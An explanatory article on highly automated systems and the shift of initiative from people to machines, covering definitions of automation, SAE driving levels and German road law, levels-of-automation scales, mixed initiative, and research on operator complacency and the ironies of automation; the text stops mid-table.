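# Highly automated systems and the shift of initiative from user to system

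## What is a highly automated system?

A highly automated system is a machine or computer program that can do most or all of a task, including deciding and acting, without step-by-step human instruction, while people keep some role in it. Many new cars come close to this on a motorway. The driver switches on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping and sets a speed. The car then measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, brakes when that vehicle brakes, and steers to stay in its lane. The driver gives no further instructions but still has to watch the road.

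The McDonnell-Douglas MD-11 airliner has a similar arrangement with more at stake. Its automation rearranges subsystems after certain hardware failures, leaving the crew less to do by hand. In some phases of flight, it also tries to infer what the pilots intend and adjusts the aircraft and engines to match the recommended procedure. Billings (1991) described these functions in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, when the aircraft was entering service.

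Older tools waited for a person to press, turn or type something, and then responded. As machines gain the ability to sense, interpret, decide and act, they start more of the exchanges between person and machine, with an alert, a proposal, an action already under way or a demand that the person take over. The power to start such an exchange is called initiative. Much of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. Specialists in that field were arguing about how to divide work between person and machine long before AI assistants existed.

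### What counts as automation

The definition of "automation" has never been fully settled. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, found an early definition in a 1956 paper by N. D. Warren, "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines". Many others followed, and by 1980 Smith and Dieterly, reviewing the literature for NASA, complained that every definition depended on the system its author had in mind. According to Gawron, Billings solved this problem in 1991 with a definition general enough for any system: a process that controls a function or task without human intervention.

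Taken literally, that describes a system with no people in it, which is far from what Billings wanted. Billings treated automation as a tool that an operator uses to do something otherwise difficult or impossible, or directs to carry out a task more or less independently. The tool may have some intelligence and even some capacity to learn, but the operator remains responsible for managing it. Billings called this "human-centered automation" and excluded two extremes from it: fully manual systems, because they contain no automation, and fully autonomous robots, because no person has a critical role in them after they are designed. Billings saw none of the complex systems of the day at either extreme. Highly automated systems also fall between the two, well toward the autonomous end.

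Another line of work defines automation by what it replaces. FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, draws on a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley to define automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. Read strictly, this definition excludes devices that do a job no human ever did. The equipment some aircraft carry to detect wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction, may be an example. Billings pointed out that such equipment can detect conditions that may not be obvious to pilots.

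In 2000, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defined automation more loosely. *Automation*, a textbook chapter on human-computer interaction with the same title as the FAA's, still quotes their definition. It covers any function that was "previously, or conceivably could be" carried out by a human operator, and the machine may perform it "partially or fully". That last phrase matters more here because it makes automation a matter of degree, as the term "highly automated" requires.

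Parasuraman and Riley also described automation abuse, in which designers automate functions and managers install them without enough thought for how people will then perform. The operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. People may therefore keep a role in a system without anybody having designed that role.

### Four functions a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens measure the degree of automation more finely by splitting the work into four functions, which Gawron lists as information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A designer can automate one of these heavily and leave another to a person.

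Automatic emergency braking runs through all four very quickly. Suppose a car is following a van and the van brakes hard.

1. Acquiring information: sensors at the front of the car measure the distance to the van, say 20 metres, and the speed at which the gap is closing, say 10 metres per second.
2. Interpreting it: the computer divides the distance by the closing speed and gets two seconds to impact if nothing changes. It also has to work out that the object is a vehicle in the car's path and not a sign beside the road.
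3. Deciding: the computer compares those two seconds with limits that its designers chose, and selects between waiting, sounding a warning and braking.
4. Acting: the car applies its brakes.

A forward collision warning system lacks the fourth step and most of the third. The car senses and interprets, but the driver has to choose a response and carry it out. *Preface to the Special Section on Human Factors and Automation in Vehicles* (Merat and Lee, 2012) introduced studies of warning systems and of systems that can also brake. Bao and colleagues followed drivers of heavy trucks for ten months and found that they left a longer time gap to the vehicle in front after prolonged driving with a warning system. Muhrer and colleagues studied a system that could also brake, and found that it braked earlier and more effectively than drivers did when something unexpected required braking. Merat and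 Lee put warnings at the lowest level of vehicle automation and considered it an open question when a machine should take control away from a driver.

Aircraft mix the functions in the same way. The ground proximity warning system, which airliners began to carry in 1975, detects that an aircraft is getting dangerously close to terrain and alerts the crew, who must decide to climb and fly the manoeuvre themselves. Billings credited the system with a sharp fall in accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. Envelope protection, a feature of some aircraft with electronic flight controls, performs all four functions and can overrule the pilot to keep the aircraft within limits set by its designers. An aircraft can carry both systems, so it makes little sense to ask how automated the whole aircraft is without specifying the task.

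The four functions overlap, though, and a system that never operates the controls can still have considerable influence over what happens. A warning system decides when something deserves the person's attention, and its silence also gives the person information. Incident reports suggested to Billings that pilots had come to rely on some alerting devices as their main source of warning after periods of dependable service, even though the devices were installed as a backup.

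### Who uses the phrase, and for what

The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, uses "highly automated" very broadly. In April 2022 it published *Human Factors in highly automated systems* (CIEHF, 2022), a white paper for people who influence decisions about developing and using technology but may have little or no background in human factors. The guidance is based on fundamental and applied research and on lessons from adverse events. Professor Ron McLeod (2022) presented it that July. The advice is not specific to one industry, and an online library for patient safety lists it for health and care staff.

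One of the white paper's nine principles is that anyone building or buying a system should specify, for each task, which of the four functions the automation will be able to perform and under what conditions it will have the authority to do so without human oversight. This separates ability from authority, which the phrase "highly automated" tends to conflate. A hospital could own software that is able to choose a drug dose and still require a pharmacist to approve every one. Under the CIEHF approach, the hospital would have to record both facts, but it would not have to decide whether the software counts as "highly" automated.

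In the United States, the term appears in the name of a government office, the Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence, which Congress created through an appropriations act of December 2019. According to the US Department of Transportation, the center helps the department's agencies review, assess and validate the safety of highly automated systems, especially where automation cuts across several modes of transport. Congress wanted it to bring together expertise in artificial intelligence, computer science, data analytics and sensors, and by December 2024 it had 12 specialists. The center's published account of its mandate doesn't specify the level of automation at which a truck, train or aircraft becomes highly automated. That may be sensible for an office that has to advise on future technologies, but it leaves the term with little specific meaning.

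The abbreviation HAS has more than one meaning. The ILO Encyclopaedia uses it for "hybrid automated system", a combination of artificially intelligent machines and the people who work with them, in settings from nuclear reactors to air traffic control. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for "human-agent system", in which people supply information, feedback or control to an agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

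### The driving levels and German law

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. The table follows the account in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

| Level | SAE name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
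| 0 | No Driving Automation | Nothing | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Helps with either speed or steering | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Helps with both speed and steering, for a time or in certain situations | Watches constantly, ready to step in at any moment |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Handles both in certain situations, and asks for a takeover at its limits | Need not watch constantly, but must take over on request |
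| 4 | High Driving Automation | Handles both in certain uses, recognises its own limits and can reach a safe state by itself | Need not watch; may be only a passenger |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives in all conditions that a normally capable driver could manage | Need not watch; may take over if the vehicle has controls |

A level 3 car needs somebody available to take over. When it reaches a situation it cannot handle, it hands the driving back, usually with a few seconds' notice. At level 4 this is no longer necessary, because the car can put itself into a safe state, for example by stopping at the roadside, even if nobody responds.

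Unfortunately, "highly automated" is used on both sides of that line. SAE uses "high automation" for level 4, while an earlier classification by German specialists, with steps numbered 0 to 4, used "highly automated" for step 3. The research service of the Deutscher Bundestag explained in 2018 that step 3 is distinct because the technology allows the driver to attend to things other than driving. Until shortly before then, German lawyers had to regard that as unlawful, or at least doubtful, since a driver who relied completely on the system would be neglecting a driver's duties.

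An amendment to the Road Traffic Act changed this in June 2017. In Haufe's text of §§ 1 to 6g of the Act, a vehicle with a "highly or fully automated driving function" needs equipment that meets six conditions. Once activated, it can control the vehicle, including speed and steering. It can comply with the traffic rules that apply to drivers. The driver can override it or switch it off by hand at any time. It can recognise when the driver needs to take control and signal this in a way the driver will see, hear, feel or otherwise notice, leaving enough time to take over. It also alerts the driver to any use that conflicts with the manufacturer's description of the system.

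Section 1b sets out the driver's rights and duties. Drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to resume driving without delay. They must resume when the system prompts them, or when they notice, or ought to notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. These provisions are slightly in tension, since a driver who may look away must still notice whatever is obvious. Whoever activates the function remains the driver in law, even with both hands off the wheel.

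A single document can use both vocabularies. In the 2026 survey by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German word for high automation refers to level 4 in the table of SAE levels and to level 3 in the chapter on liability. The German government wants to drop the term. A bill dated January 2026 would replace "highly or fully automated driving" with "automated driving", partly to match international usage and partly to keep the category distinct from autonomous driving. Few such cars exist. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for level 3 systems in production cars, then announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them because the systems were expensive and few customers wanted them.

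Researchers who run driving experiments mostly follow the older German usage. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* says research on human takeover mainly concerns "highly automated" or "conditional" driving, typically SAE level 3. In 2012, Merat and Lee made a rougher distinction between highly automated driving and "assisted" driving with a single aid such as adaptive cruise control. Readers should therefore check the set-up of any experiment on "highly automated driving", but can usually expect a driver who has to respond to takeover requests.

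### No agreed threshold

There is no agreed threshold above which a system is highly automated. The car on the motorway at the start of this section is at level 2, so it would not count as highly automated under SAE's levels or German road law, even though it does most of the steering and braking and starts each action by itself. Other scales divide the range differently. Gawron reports that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours. Endsley and Kiris used five levels in 1995, from no automation to a system that decides and acts while the human does nothing. At their second-highest level, the system also decides and acts, but the human can veto it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used ten levels.

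Whether a system does "most of a task" depends on where the task begins and ends, so a better scale would not settle the matter. Frizell (2024) makes this point about highly autonomous warships, using examples from cars. Every system is part of a larger one, so the choice of boundary is partly subjective, and the boundary may have to move later. The motorway car does nearly everything if the task is following a lane, but much less if the task is getting a child to school on time. Frizell's practical concern is systems that people believe are operating without human intervention but that turn out to need it.

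In all of these uses, the system can decide and act, and people still have a role, which is enough for a working definition. Billings asked why people should still have a role when the aircraft automation of 1991 could already perform nearly all the continuous control tasks of a flight and most of the discrete ones. Part of his answer was that he thought people were far better than computers at picking out signals in noise, reasoning under uncertainty and thinking in abstractions, and he doubted whether computers would ever match their flexibility. These abilities matter in flight because weather is hard to predict and equipment fails in ways no designer foresaw, as when a DC-10 suffered a catastrophic engine failure at Sioux City in 1989. Billings was judging the computers of 1991, however, and his comparison is now dated.

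Billings had another reason, which has held up better. US aviation rules give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority because the pilot carries the final responsibility for the flight, and more capable software does not by itself change who has to answer for an accident. German road law similarly treats the person who switched on the system as the driver. Even at level 4, where the car needs nobody at the wheel, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages list a "technical supervision" among the parties who may be liable. Since 2025, German rules have also allowed a person to take control of an autonomous vehicle remotely, so the human in a highly automated system may be outside the vehicle.

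## What changes when the system takes the initiative?

When a system takes the initiative, the person's job afterwards depends on what the system starts. A car on an icy road might start with a message (ice ahead), a question (does the driver want to avoid the hill?), a proposal (a longer but flatter route), an action (braking) or a transfer of control (the driver has to take over). These differ in what happens if the driver does nothing. After a message, the car carries on as before. If a question goes unanswered, the car waits or falls back on a default setting. A proposal usually lapses, while an action goes ahead without an answer. Ignoring a transfer of control is the most dangerous, because nobody may be driving unless the car can stop safely by itself.

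Researchers use "initiative" in several senses. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) traced the term "mixed-initiative" to a 1970 teaching program that could hold a dialogue with students, and found that the field still had no agreed definition. Some of the definitions it collected concern controlling the flow of a conversation, and others concern exercising the power to perform a task. A system can do a lot to control a conversation without exercising any power to perform a task.

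### Leading the conversation and leading the task

*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) distinguishes "dialogue initiative", which is leading the conversation, from "task initiative", which is leading the planning of the task. In its example, a student wants to take a natural language processing course to satisfy a seminar requirement and asks an adviser who teaches it. If the adviser just names the teacher, the student keeps the lead. If the adviser points out that the student must first take a course in artificial intelligence, the adviser takes the dialogue initiative, but the student still has to come up with a new plan. If the adviser also suggests taking distributed programming instead and sitting in on the language course, the adviser takes the task initiative as well.

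They then labelled 1,042 turns from planning dialogues between a "manager" and a "system" played by a person. The manager led both the conversation and the task in 70% of turns. In another 26%, the system led the conversation while the manager led the task. The system led the task in only 4%. So the system led the conversation fairly often, but mostly to inform or correct and rarely to say what should be done.

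These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When extra coders labelled a sample, their agreement on who led the task was 0.57 on a standard measure, below the 0.67 that researchers commonly want for even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown replied that the measure is unreliable when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here. The distinction doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

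For alerts, it is useful to distinguish between leading the conversation and leading the task. Software that warns a doctor that two drugs interact badly is leading the conversation. If it also recommends a replacement, it has started to lead the treatment, even though the doctor still signs the prescription.

Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of short essays from 1999, discussed how people and computers could share the lead more flexibly. James Allen's essay distinguishes four grades:

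1. Unsolicited reporting: a party may speak up when something critical arises.
2. Subdialogue initiation: a party may also open a side conversation, for example to clear up an ambiguity or correct a mistake.
3. Fixed subtask initiative: a party takes the lead on certain subtasks, which somebody has defined in advance.
4. Negotiated mixed initiative: the parties work out between them who should lead as the task goes along.

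The first two grades are mostly about conversation. At the third, the computer does a part of the task that a person chose in advance. The computer helps decide how to divide the work only at the fourth. The grades apply to people too. Perugini and Buck, in *A Language-based Model for Specifying and Staging Mixed-initiative Dialogs*, used unsolicited reporting to design more flexible dialogues for machines such as kiosks, where users may want to direct the dialogue in different ways.

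Jiang and Arkin set a stricter test, designed for robots. They split a mission into setting the goal, planning how to reach it and carrying out the plan. They count initiative in any of these parts as mixed only if the human and the robot each have the authority to take it from the other. Many systems described as mixed-initiative would fail because only the human can take control. A car with automatic emergency braking passes the test for one small part of carrying out the plan, since either the driver or the car can apply the brakes, but the driver still chooses the destination and the route.

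Goal-setting is the most significant thing a system can share with its user. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) describes a design in which goals can come from either the user or the system. This gives the system much more initiative than one that prompts the user at the right moment about a goal the user has already chosen.

### The ten-level scale

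The best-known scale of machine decision-making came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Fully independent robots were beyond the technology of the time, so they described the options in between. Their original table took up three pages. Most later readers know a condensed version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 and which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce. In slightly plainer words:

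| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing from those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it or leaving it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Saying yes |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time | Saying no in time |
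| 7 | Carries it out, and must then inform the person | Finding out afterwards |
| 8 | Carries it out, and informs the person only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Carries it out, and informs the person only if it decides to | Possibly nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

The most important step for initiative is from level 5 to level 6. Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The hospital's software detects the combination and proposes cancelling the antibiotic, but a colleague calls the doctor away to an emergency before the doctor can read the screen. At level 5, the prescription stands because nobody has approved the cancellation. At level 6, the lack of a response counts as approval, so the software cancels the prescription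 when the time runs out.

When the system takes the initiative, the person's approval is replaced by a veto, which is useful only if they have time to use it. The condensed scale gives the human a "restricted time" to object, while in the fuller description that Johnson and colleagues adapted from the 1978 report, the computer gives notice "in plenty of time to stop it". They also noticed that the original list of functions doesn't include stopping, even though the description depends on it.

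From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ in what the person finds out. At level 7, the software notifies the doctor that it has cancelled the antibiotic. At level 8, the doctor has to ask, and will need some reason to suspect that something has happened. At level 9, the software decides whether to tell the doctor. A doctor who doesn't know about a cancellation can't reverse it. There are good reasons to send fewer notices, since a doctor who gets one for every trivial adjustment may stop reading them, but at level 9 the software also decides which adjustments are trivial.

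All ten levels assume that the human starts the activity and then supervises it. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that, in the original table, only the human can request options and only the computer can "tell". The scale does not distinguish software that checks a prescription because the doctor asked from software that checks every prescription automatically, as long as both handle the result in the same way. It measures how much freedom the computer has once a decision is under way, which is related to initiative but not the same.

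A higher level of automation also doesn't always leave the person with less influence. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few. If the person has no other way to learn what the options were, this narrowing greatly affects the result. A doctor who sees only three of twelve antibiotics may have less influence over the choice than one who sees a single recommendation but already knows the other eleven.

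Johnson and colleagues prefer to ask what each party needs from the other at every step. For example, before approving an action, a person needs to know the reasoning behind it and the computer's confidence level. They also noted that the scale's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams, for which it was never intended. Sheridan has remarked that people took the published levels more seriously than expected.

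### Do the levels predict anything?

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that, at least for complicated work, a scale like this doesn't help designers make practical choices based on how much workload and how many errors to expect at, say, level 6. They had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control and found such models of little use in predicting how operators would perform.

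Jamieson and Skraaning mainly challenged a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and concluded that the degree of automation has predictable effects on performance, workload and awareness of the situation. Only four of the 18 included participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning combined those four with their own experiment, which tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. The five studies provided 15 correlations between the degree of automation and some outcome, and 12 of them were zero. For routine performance on the main task, one study found a strong negative correlation and another found a perfect positive one.

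However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. The method ranks the conditions in each experiment by whether they differ by a statistically significant amount, so an experiment too small to detect a difference can produce a zero. Experiments with professional pilots or plant operators are often small because those people are hard to recruit. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the ranking method. The 15 correlations show that there was very little basis for telling the designer of a control room what difference the level of automation would make to professionals, but they don't show that it makes none.

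Experience in industry also counts against the levels. Several airlines started with rigid definitions of automation levels in their pilot policies and later dropped them. Pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight management computer on and off in different combinations, which don't fit on a single scale. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or six meetings on two versions of the levels. The group's speaker asked a workshop in 2014 whether anybody was finding them useful, and nobody said yes.

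Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who had defended the approach in the lead article of the same journal issue. Kaber accepted that individual experiments conflict and that many use artificial tasks. But he argued that levels are handy, that designers have nothing better yet, and that researchers should make the models more detailed instead of abandoning them. He also cited the adoption of levels by SAE, which defines driving levels 0 to 5, as evidence that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a handy model that predicts poorly isn't much help in safety-critical design, and that after 65 years the concept is more likely to be the problem than a shortage of data.

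EE World Online quoted several of the other specialists who joined in. Sheridan, who helped create the scale, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected it to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". John Lee thought that using several perspectives might work better than refining a single view of who does what.

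Kaber is right that the levels are useful, but mainly as a description. "The software acts unless you object within ten minutes" clearly describes how one decision is made, and a hospital can discuss whether it wants that. But the hospital can't predict from the label "level 6" how often doctors will miss the ten-minute window.

### Dialogue, commentary and prescription

van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction*, start from the question that the ten levels leave out, which is who begins. They argue that research on people and AI has concentrated on taking turns, where a person asks and the system answers. They call this form "intermittent", and add two others, "continuous" and "proactive".

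| | Intermittent | Continuous | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Dialogue | Commentary | Prescription |
| Who starts | The user | The user or the AI | The AI |
| Trigger | An explicit cue, such as "Hey, Google" | Something in a constant stream of input, such as video | A change that meets a preset condition, such as movement near a sensor |
| What the system does | Gives an answer in a set format | Adds a response while the user carries on | Changes something, such as the lights |
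| What the user does | Interprets the answer, and may ask again | Ignores it or reacts | Need not respond, and may not notice |

Van Berkel and colleagues' example of the continuous form is a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. While the doctor moves the instrument, the system analyses the video and marks possible polyps. The doctor doesn't ask for the markers and can ignore them. Spell-checking works similarly. Interrupting the user to require a response would defeat the purpose in both cases. They mention that Clippy, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, irritated people by interrupting them.

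The drug check can take all three forms. In the intermittent form, the doctor types in warfarin and clarithromycin, asks whether they interact, and reads the answer. The check happens only if the doctor thinks of it. In the continuous form, the software checks the prescription as the doctor writes it and marks clarithromycin in red. The doctor's writing triggers the check, but the software determines when the warning appears. In the proactive form, the doctor may not be at the computer. A blood test comes back overnight showing that the patient's blood is clotting too slowly, the result meets a preset condition, and the software suspends the next dose of warfarin.

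All three forms could use the same medical knowledge, but they differ in who has to remember to check. The intermittent form fails when the doctor forgets or feels sure there is no problem. The proactive form doesn't depend on the doctor's memory, but it can suspend a dose that the doctor had good reasons to give.

This scheme leaves out systems that start an exchange because they need an answer. A car that asks the driver to take over belongs under "proactive" because it takes the initiative, but the driver still has to respond within seconds. Van Berkel and colleagues say in their text that a proactive system may need input from somebody who doesn't know what it does or even that it is there. Their table describes the easier case, in which the system finishes the job by itself.

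They expect the three forms to exist side by side, and a single product can easily combine them. A doctor who sees the red mark might type a question about it, turning commentary into dialogue.

### From action cycle to reaction cycle

The psychologist Donald Norman described ordinary tool use as a cycle of seven stages. A York University course handout (2010) lists them: forming a goal, forming an intention, specifying an action, executing it, perceiving the state of the world, interpreting it and evaluating the outcome. In Norman's example, a person is reading in an armchair as the light fades at dusk. Reading gets difficult, so the person forms a new goal of getting more light.

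van Berkel and colleagues took the same armchair and added a home automation system that turns up the lights when somebody is in the room and it is getting dark. Stage by stage, the difference looks like this:

| Stage | With an ordinary lamp | With an automatic lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The reader wants more light | The settings already assume that people in the room want light |
| Intention | The reader decides to turn on the lamp | None needed |
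| Specifying | The reader works out which switch to press | None needed |
| Executing | The reader presses the switch | The system turns up the lamp |
| Perceiving | The reader sees the room get brighter | The reader sees the room get brighter, or doesn't notice |
| Interpreting | The reader concludes that the switch worked | The reader works out what changed and why |
| Evaluating | The reader checks whether the page is readable | The reader decides whether the change was welcome |

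When the system takes the initiative, the user no longer plans or acts, but still perceives and judges. Van Berkel and colleagues call the remaining stages a "reaction cycle".

Norman called the distance between what a person intends and what a machine allows the "gulf of execution". The example in the York University handout is a film projector, which takes a long and complicated sequence of actions to set up. A machine that sets itself up benefits the user by removing that gulf completely.

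Interpreting can get harder, though. People who press a switch know why the lamp came on, but when it comes on by itself they have to guess whether the system reacted to the dusk, a movement, a timer or another person's phone. Their guess affects what they do next. If the light is too bright, they can turn it down by hand, which fixes the problem for this evening, or change the settings, which should also fix it for tomorrow. Either repair takes a full action cycle, starting from a new goal, so an automatic lamp that is often wrong can take more effort than a switch.

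The cycle can shrink further. A doctor who never learns that the software suspended a dose doesn't perceive, interpret or evaluate the change, and so doesn't react to it. The same happens at levels 8 and 9 of the older scale if nobody asks and the computer doesn't report what it did.

### Deciding in advance

Even when a lamp turns on automatically as the light fades, somebody had to decide that it should. *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI* (Herrmann, 2024) examines how people use systems that they don't operate from moment to moment. Herrmann uses "interaction-free usage" to mean phases in which none of the people who benefit from a system have to give it input intended to control it, though they may still read, watch or listen.

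The simplest case is a washing machine, which a person starts and then leaves alone. Other systems start by themselves when the surroundings change, when a share price passes a threshold or when a measurement from the user's body moves out of range. Users can also trigger a system without meaning to, as when someone arriving home walks up to the house and the light comes on.

It can be hard to say exactly where user initiative stops. Alan Dix's glossary entry *intention continuum* arranges interactions by how deliberate the user is, from pressing a button, to tipping an e-reader slightly to turn the page, to walking towards an automatic door and expecting it to open, to doing something else entirely while a system collects data. The person's movement triggers the system in every case, but only the button press is clearly a command.

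Herrmann thinks people stay involved when the system takes the initiative. They configure it beforehand, test whether it behaves as they want, and readjust it from time to time. In between, they intervene only when something goes wrong or they want something unusual. These interventions are temporary, such as overriding one setting of an air conditioner for an afternoon while the rest stays automated.

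For the drug check, most of this work happens long before a patient arrives. A hospital committee might set the goals, triggers and permissions by deciding which combinations are serious enough for a warning, which blood results should suspend a dose, and whether the software may suspend it before a doctor agrees. When the software acts at three in the morning, it is carrying out a decision that people made months earlier. In a sense it has still taken the initiative, because nobody asked it to do anything at that moment.

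The drawback of deciding earlier is that the committee can't see the patient. It has to write a rule for everyone who might meet the condition, including people whose circumstances it never considered, whereas a doctor at the bedside only has to be right about one person. Testing helps, and Herrmann expects tools for testing an automated process in advance to become an important part of interface design.

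Herrmann also predicts that interaction-free usage will become the most common way of using computers, because people will have too many processes running at once to control each of them. This seems plausible for heating, lighting and notifications, but Herrmann supports it with examples rather than measurements of how people spend their time. Herrmann offers a weaker version too, in which interaction-free usage is one important kind of use among several.

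In an example from personal communication, a host asks departing guests to send a message when they get home, and software on a guest's phone detects the arrival and sends it. The guest may have only chosen a message style once, at the beginning. Herrmann compares this with software that answers websites' cookie requests in the background, where the user is still responsible for whatever the software agrees to. People who don't trust such software will want to confirm each message before it goes out, which could take longer than writing it themselves.

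The person who decides in advance what a system should do isn't always the person who has to react later. The guest chose the settings on their own phone, but the doctor on the night shift may never have met the hospital committee that made the decisions. Van Berkel and colleagues note that many people who use a proactive system are not there when it makes its decisions or gives its explanations. In an automated house, the lights come on when the owner has chosen, and an overnight visitor may not know where the switch is.

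## What happens to people who mainly watch and respond?

When a system starts most of the actions, the person supervising it spends most of the time watching. For most of a shift, this is easier than doing the whole job by hand. But when the automation fails or meets a case it can't handle, the person has to take over a task they may not have done for months, in a situation they may not have been following closely. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes monitoring as "something people are not particularly good at doing".

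### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why watching and responding is so hard. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations. An irony here is a result opposite to what one might expect.

The argument starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to replace them with automation. Designers can only automate what they know how to automate, so the operator gets whatever is left, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and also has to cope with the designers' mistakes. The operator's remaining jobs are usually to check that the automation is working and to take over, or call somebody more experienced, when it isn't.

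Taking over from a computer requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly from one steady level to another with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in one direction and then the other. These skills fade without use, so a once-skilled operator who has been watching a computer run the plant may now be a beginner again. Rusty operators also have trouble interpreting what they see, for example whether the temperature is swinging because the plant is faulty or because they turned a control too far. They have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so the work probably requires more skill than usual.

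Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge thought they gained this knowledge only by trying things and seeing what happened, so classroom teaching without practice wouldn't be enough. Many of the people watching automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the industry was relying on skills that later generations would never acquire.

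Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Those who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, and has to decide with very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 for the claim that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm is broken. The traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

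The last problem is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check them. The operator can't redo the calculations in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it's not obvious why it should be good enough to check it.

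The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get the least practice at work.

Bainbridge supported this argument with examples and references but few measurements. Each of its premises could be true or false independently of the others. Manual skill and knowledge of the plant fade over months or years, while attention and a grasp of the current situation can fade within an hour. A laboratory experiment that lasts an afternoon can test only the faster kind of loss.

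### Experiments on missed failures and slow recovery

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people stop checking. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

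Parasuraman and colleagues found that after about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation with varying reliability. They called this "complacency". The constant condition included both consistently poor and consistently good automation, so predictability itself may lead people to check less.

When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This is in tension with Bainbridge's view that such monitoring is humanly impossible, although the sessions ended at about the point where Bainbridge expected attention to fail. It seems more likely that people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever appears to be working without them. "Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for this, since it's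 usually a sensible way to divide one's time.

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The program then failed, and they had to decide without it. Those who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide. How much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive thinking, since somebody who reads a recommendation takes in less than somebody who has to work one out. A person in this state is "out of the loop", no longer following what the automation is doing and therefore slow or unable to step in.

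Other experiments found the opposite. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber varied the level of automation in a control task. With more automation, people tended to be more aware of the situation and to have a higher workload.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and calculated how well that order matched the order of the results. A score of +1 means the measured result rose at every step up in automation, −1 means it fell at every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

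| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

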